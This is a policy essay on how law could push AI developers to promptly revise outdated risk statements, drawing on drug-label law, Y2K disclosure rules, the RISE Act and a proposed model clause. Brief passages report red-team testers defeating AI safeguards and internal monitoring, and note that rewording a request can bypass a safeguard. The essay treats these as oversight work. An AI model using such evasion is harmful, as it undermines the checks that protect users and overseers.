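The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the exact wording of a new drug's label, and the maker usually needs permission to change it. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* makes an exception when a company learns something new about a danger. The company can add or strengthen a warning, or delete a false claim about what the drug does, as soon as it sends the FDA the new text. The FDA reviews the change afterward and can reject it. A change that weakens a warning generally has to wait for approval, while an editorial correction can go in the company's annual report.

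An AI law on this model would let a developer raise a risk rating immediately but require it to justify lowering a rating or loosening a promise before doing so. The drug regulation also requires the maker to revise its advertising promptly to match the new label. A similar requirement would stop an AI developer from correcting its system card while leaving an outdated claim on its website.

To prevent needless warnings, the FDA (2008) limited these early changes to those based on newly acquired information and required sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm. A new analysis of old data can count as newly acquired information.

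Two Supreme Court cases show how this power affects a manufacturer's liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the musician Diana Levine had lost her forearm after a physician assistant injected Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan into her vein and it entered an artery. The label warned that such accidents could cause gangrene, but it didn't specifically warn about the injection method, which was riskier than a drip. Levine presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and a jury awarded her $7.4 million. Wyeth argued that it couldn't have changed a label the FDA had approved. The Court disagreed because the regulation had let Wyeth strengthen the warning on its own, and held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times."

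Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took a generic digestive drug for several years and developed a severe movement disorder. They sued the manufacturers for not warning them adequately. But federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name version, so in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled that the women couldn't sue over the label. It acknowledged that the result made "little sense" from their perspective, since they could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

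In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers strengthen warnings on their own, but it dropped the idea in its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018). Some critics said that generic manufacturers lacked the necessary data and that conflicting labels would confuse doctors, but most of the economic objections concerned lawsuits. The FDA's leaders said manufacturers had feared "significant new burdens and liabilities," according to KFF Health News' *Generic Drugmakers Get Year-End Gift As FDA Backs Off Product-Liability Rule Proposal*.

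*Wyeth* gave drug makers a strong reason to keep their warnings current, which supports the view that law prompts revision. But generic manufacturers resisted a power to update their warnings because it would have come with a duty to warn, which supports the view that law discourages speech. AI developers are in Wyeth's position, since no regulator has to approve their risk statements. If a state began approving safety frameworks word for word, developers might gain the generic manufacturers' excuse that they could not change the wording on their own.

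### A safe harbor for prompt revisions

In the late 1990s, companies hesitated to say whether their computers would keep working in the year 2000, because they might be sued if they were wrong. Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which limited lawsuits over statements that companies made in good faith. FindLaw's *Time Sensitive Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act Requirements* explains that companies could extend the act's protection to some statements made as early as January 1996 if they followed certain procedures by December 3, 1998.

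A similar law could protect an AI developer that publishes a dated revision and explains the change. The developer would not owe damages or fines for a new statement that later proved wrong, as long as it sincerely believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for it. SB 53 already exempts honest, reasonable mistakes, but only from its own fines. The new safe harbor would also cover consumer and injury lawsuits, which worry developers more.

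The chilling-effect view most clearly supports this design. But AI risk, unlike the year 2000 problem, has no date on which everyone will learn who was right. A developer could announce every month that "risks may be greater than previously stated" and claim protection whatever happened. Requiring longer warnings wouldn't prevent this. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that Anthropic's risk factors are more than four times as long as Meta's were, but a longer list can make the most serious danger harder to find. Lawmakers could instead protect only revisions that identify the old claim, the new claim and the evidence for the change.

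A safe harbor for revised statements should cover only the revision. Otherwise, a developer might win customers with a reckless claim, correct it a month later and argue in court that the safe harbor protects both statements.

The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer developers a larger reward by protecting them from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products. In return, a developer would have to publish the model's design specifications and a model card, which is similar to a system card. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, it could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Senator Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that developers now face legal risk even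 when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

The RISE Act also includes a duty to update. A developer could lose its immunity if it didn't revise these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode," according to the copy on Congress.wiki. It would have no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill rewards developers for disclosing and penalizes them for not updating, so people who hold either of the first two views could support it. However, injured patients would give up some of their claims against developers, and a company could postpone the deadline for disclosing a failure by avoiding tests that might reveal it. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

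### Keeping a revision out of evidence

Lawmakers could also let people sue over the original statement but stop them from using the revision as proof that the original was false. The 1998 act did something similar for certain formal statements about computer readiness. FindLaw's *The Year 2000 Information & Readiness Disclosure Act* says courts generally couldn't admit these statements against the company that made them as evidence of whether their contents were true. The act didn't apply to securities filings or to statements soliciting investors, so a rule copied from it wouldn't cover Anthropic's prospectus.

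A rule against using a revised risk statement as proof that the earlier one was wrong would fill much of the gap that Rule 407 leaves for AI developers, since Rule 407 protects few revisions. If someone hurt in May sued over a risk rating that the developer raised in August, they couldn't offer the new rating to the jury as proof that the old one was wrong, but they could still use the company's test results and emails.

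A rule that limits the use of revisions in court becomes easier to abuse if it also bars using them to show what the company knew. Someone injured after a revision might need it to show that the company had recognized the danger and kept selling the model unchanged. A company could also put its worst admissions in a revision to keep them from a jury. People who think disclosure laws discourage revision would want broad protection, while those who think the laws lead companies to revise would insist on an exception for later injuries. Under either version, a lawyer could still quote the revision to reporters.

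### Updates on fixed dates

If every developer had to publish its current ratings on the same day each quarter, a new report wouldn't by itself suggest that something had gone wrong, though a missing one would. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar schedule for models that companies use for their own research. Developers would report certain test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

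A fixed schedule would mainly protect readers, who would know how old a rating could be. It would also help employees who want to publish bad news, because they would no longer have to persuade an executive that an announcement is necessary. People who think competition discourages updates more than law does could also support a common publication date, since no company would have to publish its bad news alone.

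But a regular reporting schedule also gives a company an excuse to wait. If problems arise at random times and reports come out every 90 days, problems will go unreported for an average of 45 days. Serious problems need a separate deadline. Companies might also copy their previous report, as many did with their risk factors after the SEC made that section mandatory. Regulators could make copying easier to spot by requiring the date of the last test next to each rating.

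### Confidential reports

Some developers might be more candid if their reports were confidential. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report confidentially to government, including about models they are still training. They would also share information about their test results, safeguards, incidents and near misses with independent experts and other developers. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join.

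The proposal differs from the confidential reporting that California and the EU already require mainly in that companies would share reports with rivals. If one company found that simply rewording a request could defeat a common safeguard, its competitors could check their own safeguards before criminals noticed. Kolt, who did the work at Google DeepMind, and his coauthors would keep commercially sensitive details from competitors and remove companies' names from some reports. They acknowledge that a reader might guess the company from the tests it ran. This could be easy because there are only about a dozen leading developers.

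Kolt and colleagues warn that if companies must disclose safety tests, fear of liability could deter them from testing rigorously. They suggest a safe harbor for information that developers report, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and with auditors approved by regulators. For a voluntary system, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

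The chilling-effect view supports confidential reporting, and people who blame commercial pressure might also support it, because it protects companies from competitors as well as plaintiffs. But it can leave the public uninformed. If a hospital is relying on an old claim about a model's safeguards, a frank report to the government doesn't help the hospital unless an official acts on it.

Charnock and colleagues would give the public a general summary and reserve sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders. They concede that a regulator might still dislike what it reads, but argue that developers benefit from finding problems before they cause an incident. A legislature could add a deadline, such as 30 days, for telling the public that a claim no longer holds. The developer could keep the technical details secret, but would need the regulator's written permission to delay the announcement.

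### Outside review

An outside reviewer may discover that a claim is wrong before the company does. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways around safeguards after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them access to unreleased versions of their systems.

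Independent review fits the view that law prompts revision, because review makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent, as audits did in the worked example. It can also protect a careful developer by letting it show a court that independent experts had found its reasoning sound.

A company could weaken a review by choosing a friendly reviewer, paying for a narrow study or withholding important records. Reviewers may also soften their criticism if they depend on the company for future access. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a safe harbor for outside evaluators, so that fear of legal trouble doesn't discourage their research. A regulator could also choose the reviewers and pay them from a fee on all large developers.

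Compulsory review before publication could slow revisions. For warnings, it may be better to follow the example of the drug-label rule and have the experts check the company's work after it publishes.

### Penalties for leaving a known error uncorrected

SB 53 has no express duty to correct outdated statements. A legislature could add one and fine a company for each day it knowingly left a material error in place. At $1 million a day, the fine would take 100 days to reach the $100 million needed to change the developer's decision in the worked example.

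This design protects people who rely on the old statement, and those who think law prompts revision would favor it. Those who hold the third view would support it only if the fines were large enough to be comparable to lost sales.

The word "knowingly" is a problem because companies can avoid knowing. If prosecutors need a written finding, lawyers may discourage employees from writing one, as they did after the Capital One ruling. Drug law sets a lower threshold. A regulation quoted in *Wyeth* required a new warning as soon as there was "reasonable evidence" linking a drug to a serious hazard. An AI law could use that standard, but it would have to allow for honest disagreement.

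### A "Public Risk Statement" for everyone else

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, proposed in October 2026 that Anthropic file a second document alongside its prospectus, covering harms to people who don't own its shares. He called this document a "Public Risk Statement," though the phrase ordinarily refers to anything a developer says about risk.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of others. Delaware already requires such companies to issue a periodic statement on how they have served the people their conduct materially affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts but not their results. For the statement, he would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with Oxfam, whose cases include a doctor in Poland who lost skills by relying too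 much on an algorithm. The statement would explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have enough time and authority to overrule it.

The proposal would broaden what counts as an important change. A finding that nurses rarely catch a model's mistakes might barely affect Anthropic's share price but matter a great deal to patients. Chakravorti argues that such harms could eventually affect shareholders too.

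People who want law to prompt revision could support the document if it came with a duty to keep it current. Supporters of the chilling-effect view would worry that the document gave plaintiffs more admissions to use. The company could also fill it with general remarks about society. Some of the register's cases involve other organizations' systems, so a useful statement would have to distinguish harms caused by Anthropic's own products from the harms of AI in general.

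### A model clause

A legislature could combine several of these ideas in a short clause:

A disclosure law could require a developer to publish a dated revision within 14 days of its risk-assessment staff having reasonable grounds to believe that a public risk statement is materially misleading. The revision would have to quote the old statement, give the new one and summarize the evidence, but could omit details that would help someone cause harm. If the developer published the revision on time and in good faith, nobody could use it in court to prove that the old statement was false or unreasonable when made. This protection would not cover the old statement, the evidence behind the revision, or the developer's conduct after it had that evidence. It also would not apply to a revision that weakens a commitment, which the developer would have to publish, with its reasons, at least 30 days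 before acting on it.

Suppose a developer rates a biological-weapons risk "very low" in March. On June 3 its researchers get strong evidence that the risk is moderate, and it publishes the higher rating on June 15. Someone harmed in April can't use the new rating to prove that the March rating was wrong. They can still obtain the March test records, which will help them if the company skipped an obvious test. Someone harmed in July can use the revision to show that the company knew of the danger and left the model unchanged.

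If the developer waits until September, it loses the protection. The fourteen-day period starts when its risk staff have the evidence, so executives can't extend it by arguing about the wording. That should usually be enough time to repeat a simple test. If a longer test later shows that the alarm was false, the developer can publish another revision. But the clause doesn't compensate developers for lost sales, so some might still stay silent unless audits or whistleblowers make discovery likely.

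The model clause helps much less when a developer loosens a promise. Suppose a developer has promised outside testing before every major release but wants to launch a model on October 20 without it. SB 53 would let it explain the change after the launch, but the model clause would require it to announce the change by September 20. Customers would have a month to object or find another supplier, and anyone who had signed a long contract because of the promise could use the announcement in court.

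The clause would work less well when people disagree about what the promise meant. If OpenAI's note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card only clarified its framework, paragraph (d) wouldn't apply. If the note weakened a commitment, as critics believed, OpenAI would have had to publish it by January 6, 30 days before the release. A developer could avoid the dispute by giving 30 days' notice of any change that might weaken a commitment, but it might be reluctant to wait if a rival was about to release a model.
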